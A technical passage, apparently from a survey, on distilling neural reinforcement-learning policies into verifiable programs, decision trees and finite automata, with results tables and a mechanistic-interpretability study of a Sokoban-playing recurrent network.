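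The proof covers the program and the combination of network and shield, but not the network alone. The same is true of shields derived from dL, but a person usually writes the control envelope for those, whereas here a computer finds both the program and its invariant. The car stays safe even if the program copies the network poorly, though a poor copy reduces the reward somewhat when the shield falls back on it.

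### Newer ways to copy a network

These methods date from 2018 and 2019. Saulières found only five works up to 2024 that copy a policy into a program, three of them by Verma, Zhu and their colleagues. Later work has mostly relaxed the requirements of copying or dropped the network.

One of the five is INTERPRETER, from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It fits an oblique tree, whose conditions may combine several inputs, as in "2 × speed − gap > 0", and then rewrites the tree as a program. The programs reportedly match the networks' performance, and people can edit them.

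DAgger and VIPER both need access to the network during training, so they can't be used if only a log of its past behaviour is available. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) distil a policy from such a log into a linear policy. Like VIPER, their method gives some mistakes more weight than others. Their motivating case is financial trading, where the choice of whether to buy makes little difference on most days and most of the profit comes from a few large price movements.

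Their method balances two aims: to choose actions that are valuable according to the network's Q-function, and to give every action a similar probability to the network's. These correspond to the two terms of a lower bound:

J(P) − J(N) ≥ A − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³)

Here J is the expected total reward, no longer a cost, and γ is the discount factor from the previous section. A is the average advantage of P's actions over N's, and is usually negative. D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. If γ = 0.99 and D = 0.02, the last term is 198, although the total reward cannot exceed 100 when each step earns at most 1. The bound is useful as a training objective, but it therefore guarantees very little about a finished copy. In the experiments, the method could outperform plain imitation, particularly in trading.

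### Learning a new program instead

In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) use gradient descent to learn programs directly from reward, so the programs do not describe any network. This is difficult because gradient descent requires small changes, and adding a branch to a program such as "if A then brake" is not a small change.

Their method starts with a weighted mixture of programs and adjusts the weights and the constants together. An older method, π-PRL, trained a similar mixture but then kept only the most likely program. In Ant CrossMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must get through a maze, the mixture scored 363. The single program scored −506, and further training raised that to −224. If one program has 60% of the weight in a mixture, keeping only that program discards everything that training stored in the others.

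DiPRL penalises the mixture's entropy, a measure of how widely the weight is spread. By the end of training, nearly all the weight is on one program and little remains to discard. Hu and colleagues compared the results with neural policies trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with trees that VIPER extracted from those policies:

| Task | Network (PPO) | Tree copied from it (VIPER) | New program (DiPRL) |
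|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −98.6 | −97.1 | −110.8 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander | 283 | 164 | 260 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | −780 | −1,107 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | −657 | −997 | 220 |

Higher numbers are better in every row. The trees and programs were at most six levels deep, and each entry averages only three runs. In DoorKey and LunarLander, the network performed well, but copying it lost much of that performance. In the last two tasks, the network itself was bad and not worth copying, and learning a program directly worked much better. The program for Ant CrossMaze still scored lower than π-PRL's mixture had before it was reduced to a single program.

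Another way to learn a program is to train a network to write it. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write programs for Karel, a small robot that moves through a grid and handles markers. The transformer builds each program by applying one grammar rule at a time, and the reward depends on the finished program. An earlier system, LEAPS, represents programs as lists of numbers, with similar lists for programs that behave similarly, and searches among those lists. After training on 50,000 programs, the transformer did at least as well as LEAPS on five of six tasks, and it tried 28 to 63 different programs per task, compared with 295 to 30,278 for LEAPS.

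Krishnan and colleagues also learned rules for choosing chess moves from 1,297 moves by beginners. The rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, which is a low standard. This part of their work is closer to extraction, although it copies human play.

### Programs written by language models

A general language model can also write the program. In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), a language model receives a description of the task and a simple working program, runs experiments, reads the results and revises the code. The finished program runs without the language model. It draws on the language model's general knowledge of, for example, how to balance a pole. The language model never controls the pole itself, so the method doesn't distil a neural policy, despite its name.

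Zheng and colleagues tested ten language models on 27 control tasks and scaled the scores from 0 to 1:

| Method | Average score | Score on tasks with discrete actions | Score on tasks with continuous actions | Time to build | Time to run all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 0.728 | 0.864 | 0.633 | 23.0 hours | 96 seconds |
| Neural policies (PPO) | 0.656 | 0.733 | 0.603 | 5.1 hours | 147 seconds |

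The starting programs scored 0.204 on average. Five of the ten language models produced programs that beat PPO overall. The programs ran on a CPU and the neural policies ran on a GPU.

Zheng and colleagues used small neural policies, with two layers of 64 units, and trained them with a single random seed for at most a million steps per task. Larger networks or longer training might well have closed the gap. With GLM-5.3, the average score ranged from 0.466 to 0.722 depending on the software through which the language model edited and tested its code.

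On average, the first successful revision brought 69% of a run's total improvement. Revisions that changed the program's structure succeeded about as often as those that changed only its constants, but they were more than five times as likely to bring at least a quarter of the total improvement. This is consistent with the model starting with a suitable control strategy and needing a few attempts to write it as a program, whereas NDPS has to find the structure by trying candidates.

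These results concern performance. A safety proof for such a program would take the same work as for one written by a person.

### Do programs generalise better than networks?

Verma and colleagues reported that their programs drove more slowly than networks on the training tracks but could also drive on new tracks, where the networks crashed. Similar results for other tasks led many researchers to conclude that programs generalise better. Rajabpour and colleagues repeated several of these experiments and dispute that conclusion.

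Their explanation for TORCS is that the programs simply drove more slowly. They trained new networks with a reward that gave half as much credit for forward speed. The table gives lap times, with new tracks indented by a dash:

| Track | Program (NDPS) | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| – G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 |
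| – E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 |
| Aalborg | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| – Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 |
| – Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 |

The cautious networks could often drive on the new tracks, and after training on Aalborg they were faster than the program. But only 13 of 30 training runs on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg produced a network that could finish a lap of its training track. Of the 13 from G-Track-1, about three quarters could also finish G-Track-2 and about two thirds could finish E-Road. All 4 from Aalborg could finish both new tracks. The program succeeded in all three of its runs. So networks can generalise here, but the evidence doesn't show that they do so as reliably as the program.

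In the Karel tasks, the difference came from the inputs. The programs could sense only the cells next to the robot, while one of the earlier networks received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view, plus its own last action. It learned on grids of at most 12 by 12 cells and solved four of five tasks perfectly on grids of 100 by 100, while the programs from LEAPS solved only two perfectly. With a local view, a network can easily learn a rule like "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size.

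This could be taken to support programs, because a programming language with few sensors removes distracting inputs automatically, whereas someone had to know which inputs to remove for the network. Rajabpour and colleagues agree that sparse inputs are a key advantage of programs, but the advantage comes from the inputs, so a network given sparse inputs can have it too.

Neither programs nor networks did clearly better on a parking task, in which the agent had to leave a space tighter than any it had trained on. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of 15 networks did, but the average success rate was 16% for the programs and 18% for the networks.

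Rajabpour and colleagues expect programs to have an advantage in tasks that need data structures such as queues, which are hard for networks to learn. They illustrate this with a maze that has too few walls for wall-following to work. A language model wrote a program for breadth-first search, which explores all nearby cells before more distant ones. The program solved every test maze, including much larger ones, while neural policies with memory scored about 0.1 out of 1. The comparison is uneven because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, and because the program's score comes from a single run of the system.

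The dispute matters less for verification than it may seem, because success on two or three new tracks adds little to a proof that covers every track satisfying certain conditions. Without a proof, the TORCS results are a reason to test a program at the speed at which it will drive, since it may have avoided crashing only by driving slowly.

### Size, performance and readability

A tree of 999 nodes has 499 conditions and 500 leaves. If it is balanced, a person can follow any single decision by reading about nine conditions. To understand the whole policy, they would have to read all 500 leaves and work out how they fit together. A solver can easily check 500 linear cases, so a tree can be easy to verify even when it is practically unreadable.

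How large a program must be depends on the task. A DiPRL program gets the maximum score in CartPole with a single condition:

    if −0.16 − 0.31·position − 2.1·velocity − 6.6·angle − 2.3·rotation > 0
    then push left
    else push right

When the other three values are zero, the policy pushes left if the pole leans left by more than about 0.024 radians, and otherwise pushes right. So the cart moves in the direction the pole is falling, as it should. An ordinary tree, which compares one input at a time, would need many branches to approximate this sloping boundary. Oblique conditions therefore make trees smaller but each condition harder to read, and a reader would learn very little from a weighted sum of fifty inputs.

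Extracted trees can be larger than they need to be. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees, although much smaller than DAgger's, do not achieve the best possible performance for their size. Saulières cites an oblique tree with 1.1% as many parameters as the network it copies. Beyond a certain point, though, smaller programs usually perform worse, as they did in LunarLander and on the race tracks.

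Few researchers have tested whether people understand such programs. Saulières describes one user study by Andrew Silva and colleagues in which people found small decision trees easier to interpret than a neural network. Hu and colleagues leave such a study to future work, and so do Krishnan and colleagues, who suggest using a program's size as a proxy in the meantime.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes to measure a policy's readability without human evaluators, using the time the policy takes to compute an action and the memory it occupies. All policies must first be translated into a common language, because otherwise the measurements would mainly compare software libraries. Trees, networks and formulas can then be compared on one scale. These measurements are a rough substitute for human evaluators, since two programs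 that differ only in the names of their variables, "gap" in one and "x17" in the other, get the same score.

### Running the program instead of the network

The strongest reason to deploy an extracted program is that the proof then applies to the controller that runs. Nobody has to show how faithful the program is to the network, and the network can be as large as training requires because it is used only to produce the program. The program also takes little compute to run, and an engineer can correct a faulty branch and repeat the proof without retraining.

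The copy can perform worse than the network. On Aalborg, the NDPS program takes 49 seconds longer per lap than the fastest network. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application. If a car must not crash, a slower lap matters little. Where the loss is too great, Zhu and colleagues' method keeps most of the network's performance by using the program only when the network's action is unsafe.

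Replacing the network is harder when its input is an image. The trees for Pong needed the positions of the ball and paddles as input, and some of the methods in Saulières's survey first extract objects from the screen. In a real car, another network would have to find the relevant objects, and its accuracy would need separate evidence, as with the distance estimates discussed earlier. Hu and colleagues warn that people may trust a program too much because they can read it, even when nobody has validated its behaviour.

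Someone may want to understand an existing network rather than replace it, because the network is already in use or is the object of study. For that purpose, the program is only a hypothesis about the network, and its score as a controller is weak evidence that the hypothesis is correct.

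## Extracting an automaton from a policy

A decision tree over the current observation always gives the same action for the same observation, so it can't copy a policy whose actions depend on the past. Suppose the parcel robot from the first section travels between a depot at the left end of its corridor and a customer's door at the right end. It has to go right when it is carrying a parcel and left otherwise, but the camera image is the same in both cases. A tree that receives only the image gives one direction for the whole corridor, however many branches it has.

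A finite-state controller adds a small memory. For the robot, two memory nodes are enough:

| Memory node | Observation | Action | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| outward | depot or corridor | right | outward |
| outward | door | deliver | homeward |
| homeward | door or corridor | left | homeward |
| homeward | depot | load | outward |

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) gives an even smaller example, in which an agent can't tell three states apart. If the agent always goes up, it reaches its goal with probability 1/3. With two memory nodes, it can alternate between up and down and reach the goal with probability at least 0.9, as required.

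### A controller as a PDL program

PDL programs are regular expressions built from actions and tests, and every finite automaton has an equivalent regular expression. The robot's controller becomes the program *rounds*:

((¬door? ; right)∗ ; door? ; deliver ; (¬depot? ; left)∗ ; depot? ; load)∗

The program no longer needs memory nodes, because a run's position in the program holds the same information. But [rounds]safe covers only the states after complete round trips, so it could be true even if the robot hit someone in the middle of the corridor on every trip. The regular expression can also be exponentially larger than the automaton.

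It is usually better to keep the memory node as part of the state and turn each row of the table into a branch. Let *out* be true in the outward node and false in the homeward one. The program *step* is then

    if out and not at the door then right
    if out and at the door then deliver ; out := false
    if not out and not at the depot then left
    if not out and at the depot then load ; out := true

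where exactly one branch applies each time. PDL has no assignments, so "out := false" is an atomic program whose effect the model has to specify. The formula [step∗]safe now covers the state after every branch.

Keeping the nodes also helps with the proof, because each node can have its own condition. To prove that the robot never tries to deliver a parcel it doesn't have, we can use the loop invariant "*out* is true exactly when the robot has a parcel". Going right or left changes neither *out* nor whether the robot has a parcel, *deliver* makes both false, and *load* makes both true. So if the robot starts in the outward node with a parcel, it has one whenever it reaches the *deliver* branch. For a recurrent network, a good extraction method finds hidden states that may mean "has a parcel".

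A controller that chooses at random needs a probabilistic model checker instead, because translating it into PDL loses the probabilities.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of query. The teacher answers a membership query by giving the output after a given sequence of inputs. It answers an equivalence query by confirming that a proposed automaton is correct or supplying a sequence on which it fails.

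Suppose a network receives a series of readings, each either *clear* or *alarm*, and stops a vehicle for good after the first alarm. L\* begins by asking for the output before any reading and after each possible first reading:

| Readings so far | Output |
|---|---|
| none | drive |
| clear | drive |
| alarm | stop |

The sequence *clear* has the same output as no readings, so L\* assigns both to one state. The sequence *alarm* has a different output and needs a second state. L\* then queries *alarm, clear* and *alarm, alarm*. Both give "stop", so both belong to the second state. Every state now has a successor for every reading, so after five membership queries L\* proposes an automaton with two states, "driving" and "stopped". An alarm moves the automaton from "driving" to "stopped", and no reading moves it back. The teacher confirms that the automaton is correct.

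Now suppose the vehicle stops only at the second alarm. The first three outputs are all "drive", so L\* proposes an automaton with a single state that always drives. The teacher rejects this with the counterexample *alarm, alarm*. L\* then also compares sequences by the output after one more alarm. This output is "drive" if there has been no alarm and "stop" if there has been one, so these two situations need separate states. Further queries reveal the third state, in which the vehicle has stopped.

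Learning an automaton is much easier when the learner can choose its questions. L\*, which does this, needs time polynomial in the number of states, whereas finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed list of examples is NP-hard, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) points out.

### A recurrent network as the teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used a trained recurrent network as the teacher for L\* in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the sequence. An equivalence query covers infinitely many sequences, so they replaced it with a comparison between the automaton from L\* and a second automaton built from the network's hidden state.

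The method builds the second automaton by dividing the possible hidden states into regions and treating each region as one state. It starts with a single region. To find where a reading leads from a region, it tries the reading on one hidden state there. It then explores both automata side by side and runs the network on any sequence on which they disagree. If the L\* automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise, some region contains hidden states that behave differently, and the method splits that region.

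The method returns "equivalent" when no disagreement is left between the two automata. Weiss and colleagues state that this doesn't guarantee that either automaton agrees with the network. Suppose the network's memory of an alarm fades, so the vehicle drives off again after 500 clear readings. The method may try a clear reading on a hidden state from just after the alarm, find that it leads back into the same region, and stop exploring there. It would then accept an automaton in which the vehicle stays stopped forever.

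Weiss and colleagues tested the method on 54 networks they had trained on randomly generated automata. For 36 of the networks, the method returned "equivalent" for the exact automaton behind the training data. For one, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

Counterexamples are more reliable than the answer "equivalent", because each comes from running the network. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. However, the extraction failed. The last automaton had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

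These networks only accept or reject sequences. A policy may have more than two outputs, so it needs a Moore machine, an automaton that labels each state with an action. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* applies this approach to transformers.

Applying L\* to policies raises two further difficulties. L\* may query sequences that the environment can't produce, such as the depot immediately after the customer's door, and the automaton may need extra states to handle them. L\* also requires a short list of possible observations. For an agent built on a language model, somebody first has to reduce each text to one of a few events, and the automaton can describe the agent only in terms of those events.

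### Rounding the memory to a few values

For policies that receive images, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, developed a method that makes the network itself discrete:

1. Run the trained network and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each image.
2. Train two small networks, one for hidden states and one for features, to compress each record into a list of units with the values −1, 0 or 1 and then to reconstruct it. These are the quantised bottlenecks.
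3. Insert the bottlenecks into the original network, so that all memory and all observations pass through them.
4. If the result plays worse, train it further to match the original network's action probabilities.
5. Run it again, record every transition between discrete memory states, and merge states to get the smallest equivalent machine.

A bottleneck with 64 units has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible values, but the networks used at most a few thousand of them. The table gives the range over four bottleneck sizes for each Atari game:

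| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | Observation symbols after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

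In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The machine doesn't do this, so the game times out. The moment is rare, and the bottlenecks had not learned to reconstruct it well. The error would barely change a measure of fidelity, but it reduces the score by almost half.

The machines also leave most combinations of state and observation undefined. A Pong machine with 380 states and 374 observation symbols has about 142,000 combinations, and the recorded games contain only a small fraction of them. If we translated the machine into PDL row by row, the program would get stuck at every missing combination, and a box formula would hold trivially there. The merging algorithm that Koul and colleagues used was designed for tables with such gaps, and it can fill them in any way that makes the machine smaller.

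### Do the Atari policies need memory or observations?

Koul and colleagues concluded from the small machines that the Pong policy doesn't need memory, since the current observation alone determines the action. In Bowling and Freeway, the machine produces a fixed sequence of moves regardless of the image.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, examined the machines before merging. They looked for decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. Then they tried removing the branches at each decision point, least used first, and kept a change if the score didn't fall by more than a set amount. Some of their results are:

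| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points left | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21, 21 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 100, 100 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 1,820, 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500, 500 |
| LunarLander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180, 172 |

In all seven Atari games studied, no decision points were left, so a fixed sequence of moves scored as well as the policy. One Pong machine branched into several loops at the start of each round, any of which would have won the point. The images that led to different loops were almost identical, differing only in the ball's starting position, which changed slightly between odd and even rounds.

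The two conclusions about Pong are compatible. These versions of the games are deterministic, so the image and the number of steps so far each determine what happens next, and a policy can use either one alone. The pruning shows that a policy can win Pong without using the image, but the pruned machine is a different policy from the original network, which still responds to the ball's position.

Merging states can also create decision points. The Boxing machine had 1,274 states and no decision points before merging, while the smallest equivalent machine had 19 states, all of them decision points. Because the algorithm merges states from different moments of the game, the smaller machine has to use the image to tell those moments apart. A reader who saw only this machine would wrongly conclude that the policy reacts to its opponent.

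In the study's three control tasks, which start from random positions, the observations do matter. The pruned CartPole machine mostly alternates between pushing left and pushing right, depending on how the pole is moving. The LunarLander machine kept almost all its decision points and was too large to describe concisely. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, different games led to mostly separate sets of states, and they could not easily analyse the result.

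### Controllers that a model checker can verify

Given a formal model of the environment, tools can also verify an extracted controller efficiently, whereas verifying a recurrent policy directly is hard in general, according to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023). Carr and colleagues use a quantised bottleneck to extract a controller, then combine it with the model to form a Markov chain in which each state pairs an environment state with a memory node. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability that the controller satisfies a temporal formula, such as "avoid obstacles until you reach the target".

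If the probability is too low, they measure how random the controller's actions are at the pairs responsible. Nearly random actions suggest that the network never learned which action to take, so they train it more from those states. If the actions are nearly deterministic but the controller still fails, they add memory nodes. In the example with three identical-looking states, "always go up" is deterministic, so the method adds the second node that solves the problem.

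In their largest test, a robot crossed an area with moving obstacles, modeled with 160,000 states. A nine-node controller reached the target safely with probability 0.98, and the whole process took about 2.3 hours. A standard tool ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. On the smallest maze, however, the extraction method took 80 seconds, while another standard solver took 0.3 seconds. Carr and colleagues describe their controllers as within 2% of the optimum, but in one of their mazes the controller's expected cost was 13.29, about 10% more than the 12.04 that a solver returned.

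Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report results for larger models, but without a direct comparison to the method of Carr and colleagues, which they could not run. They train a recurrent policy by reinforcement learning, then train a second network to copy its actions. The second network's memory can take only a chosen number of values. Evaluating this network for every combination of memory value and observation gives a complete table, although the entries for combinations that never occurred in training are extrapolations.

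The controllers in this table have three memory nodes each, and higher values are better:

| Task | States | Standard solver | Neural policy, simulated | Extracted controller, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
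| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The last three rows give the probability of reaching a goal. The solver did better than the extracted controllers on the small *rocks* model but worse on the large ones. The verified values apply to the controllers and are guarantees only if the controller runs in place of the network.

Three memory nodes may sound readable, but *evade* has about 158,000 possible observations, so its controller is a table with some 474,000 rows.

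An automaton's memory can also be too small to match the neural policy. Hudák and colleagues looked for a single controller that performs well in thousands of variants of a task, judged by the worst one. On one task, the controller fell further behind the neural policy as that policy improved. When they let the second network keep a continuous memory, it matched the original policy again, so the loss came from the limit on memory.

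### Graphs from recorded behaviour

A policy without memory has no hidden state to round, but one can still build an automaton from a log of its behaviour. To make a policy graph, an analyst describes each recorded state by a few true-or-false features, creates a node for every combination that occurs, and labels the edges with actions and their frequencies. The nodes represent situations in the environment, so the graph describes the policy and its environment together and may no longer apply if the environment changes. Saulières lists nine works up to 2024 that fit some kind of graph to a trained policy, including the two Atari studies.

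The choice of features determines what the graph can show. Suppose the parcel robot can sense whether it has a parcel, so it needs no memory, but the analyst records only its location. In the log, the robot goes right in half of the corridor steps and left in the other half. If crossing the corridor takes eight steps, the graph gives a probability of 1/256 that the robot crosses from left to right without turning, although it does so on every delivery. Adding the feature "has a parcel" splits the corridor node in two and removes the apparent randomness.

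*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes a way to find such problems. It attributes an intention to the agent when the graph gives a high enough probability that the agent will fulfil a certain goal. It then searches the log for stretches where the agent has no attributed intention, or has one that goes unfulfilled for a long time. These stretches may occur because the features merge two different situations, in which case a person can revise the features. The method does not establish whether anything inside the network corresponds to the intention.

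### Counting and undecidability

Some policies have no equivalent finite automaton. Suppose a robot walks *n* steps into an unmarked tunnel, receives a signal to return, and has to take exactly *n* steps back. The correct sequences have the form aⁿbⁿ, with *a* for a step in and *b* for a step back. Since there are more than *k* possible values of *n*, an automaton with *k* states must be in the same state after two different numbers of steps in, *i* and *j*. From then on it behaves the same in both cases, so it takes the wrong number of steps back in at least one of them.

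An automaton can still be correct up to a fixed nesting depth. Weiss and colleagues saw this with networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, which also requires counting. Each automaton that L\* proposed was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The extraction reached depth 8 within its time limit. In one of the last counterexamples, the network accepted an unbalanced sequence, so it had not quite learned to count either.

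On a real computer, the hidden state can take only finitely many values, so every recurrent network is in principle a finite automaton. But a hidden state of 50 32-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible values, so this automaton may be far too large to write down.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent network with exact arithmetic is equivalent to an automaton. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove this for ReLU networks that assign a weight to every string, in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their automaton uses a single letter and stops with probability 1/2 at each step, so a string of *n* letters has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Their network simulates an arbitrary computer program, and one of its hidden units stays at zero until the program halts. While this unit is zero, the network gives every string the same weight as the automaton.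 When the unit changes, the weights change too. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program never halts, and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

The result depends on unlimited precision, and it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular trained network. Marzouk and de la Higuera also consider networks whose weights form a proper probability distribution. Even with a few bits of precision, it is NP-hard to decide whether such a network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than a given amount on some string up to a given length.

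Two deterministic automata are much easier to compare than two neural networks. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that the comparison takes polynomial time. An engineer can therefore extract one automaton before retraining a network and another afterwards, and check whether they differ, although the automata may not reflect every change in the network.

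## Reading an algorithm from weights and activations

The extraction methods described so far fit a program to a network's actions or reduce its memory to a few values. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network's weights and activations (the numbers its units output for a particular input) to try to work out which algorithm it carries out. This can distinguish programs that match the network's actions equally well but describe different computations, as in the example of the robot with two bumpers. One of the most detailed results for policies concerns a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

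### A Sokoban player without a planner

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies are 10 by 10 grids, including an outer wall, with four boxes and four targets.

Earlier learning systems for such puzzles typically used a model of the game and a search procedure that tries out moves in it. The network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) has neither. It is recurrent, and its memory is a stack of grids called channels, each the size of the board. Each layer updates a square's values from the values at that square and its neighbours, using the same weights at every square. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs them three times before every move.

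After reinforcement learning, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Three networks with a built-in structure for planning solved between 56% and 84%.

Guez and colleagues used behavioural tests to judge whether the network plans. One tested whether it benefits from more time. When they made the network wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level, its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

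In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters and looked for the source of this gain. On levels that the network solves only with extra time, it puts the first box on a target about four steps too early when it doesn't get that time. The network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually at the beginning of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. Making it wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of these early circles, so it probably walks most of them to gain time.

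A network that plans would behave like this, but so might one with a large collection of learned rules of thumb.

### Finding the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for the plan. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes one weighted sum of activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. For every square, one probe predicted the direction in which the next box would leave it, or that no box ever would. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next enter the square.

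Each probe used only the 32 activations at one square of one layer and had 160 weights, too few to compute a route by itself. The probes were far more accurate than similar ones given the board instead of the activations. Their accuracy also rose when the network had more time before its first move, which is consistent with the network improving a plan step by step.

A network may contain information that it never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. Then they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route:

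| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Same, with random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 handmade ones, so this was a fairly easy test. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used difficult standard levels and tried to change the direction of single moves. For boxes, changing a move to a given direction worked in 49% of cases, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 83%. Some of the failures were moves that would have ruined the level. For the player's moves, the figures were only 7% and 21%. The plan these probes can change is therefore mainly a plan for the boxes.

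### How the network builds a path

The plan turned out to be even easier to read. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that single channels stand for directions. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box at that square will later move right. They inspected all 96 channels of the network:

| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
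|---|---|
| future moves of boxes | 20 |
| future moves of the player | 10 |
| future moves in several directions | 29 |
| the player's next action | 8 |
| positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| no clear meaning | 21 |

The first three rows cover the 59 path channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they erased only 37 randomly chosen path channels, and by only 10.5% when they erased the 37 non-path channels.

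They then read from the weights how the network builds a path:

1. **Start.** Some weights respond to boxes and targets and put positive values near them in the path channels.
2. **Extend.** Other weights copy a value to the next square along the channel's direction, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Weaker weights copy it into a channel for another direction, which adds a turn.
3. **Stop.** Walls and targets add negative values, so that the path does not run past them.
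4. **Backtrack.** If a path ends at a wall, the weights from step 2 also spread the negative value back along it. The path fades, and another one can take its place.
5. **Choose.** Where two directions compete at a square, each channel lowers the other's value until only the stronger remains.
6. **Act.** A few channels pick out the direction at the player's square and pass it on to the output.

Suppose a box stands at square 1 of a straight corridor and its target is square 5. In an idealised version of the algorithm, the first update marks squares 1 and 4 in the "right" channel, and the second marks 2 and 3, which completes the plan "push right from 1, 2, 3 and 4". Working only forwards from the box would take four updates.

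Taufeeque and colleagues checked several of these steps by intervening on the network. To test backtracking, they made the negative values positive. This stopped the path from fading in 85% of the tested cases for channels that hold distant moves, but in only 49% for channels that hold the next few moves. In another test, they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" compete, and both routes stayed active.

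The algorithm also explains why the network can choose a longer path even though each step reduces its reward. The network usually takes the shortest path, because a short path usually connects first. But when Taufeeque and colleagues set the network's memory so that a 13-square path and a 7-square path were each missing only two squares, the network chose the longer one.

On large boards, the values fade before the path is complete. Suppose each extension keeps 80% of a value. After ten squares, about 11% is left. If we multiply the weights by 1.2, each extension keeps 96%, so about 66% is left after ten squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the real network's recurrent weights by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before. Larger factors could make the values chaotic.

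### How much of the player this explains

The two studies by Taufeeque and colleagues differ on whether the network searches. In 2024 they defined search as generating several plans, predicting the value of each and choosing the best, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not do this. In 2025 they found competing paths and a mechanism that selects one, and described the algorithm as planning in both directions. The values in the channels guide the choice like estimates of future reward, but unlike the reward, they don't fall as the path gets longer. So whether this counts as search depends on how strictly one defines "value".

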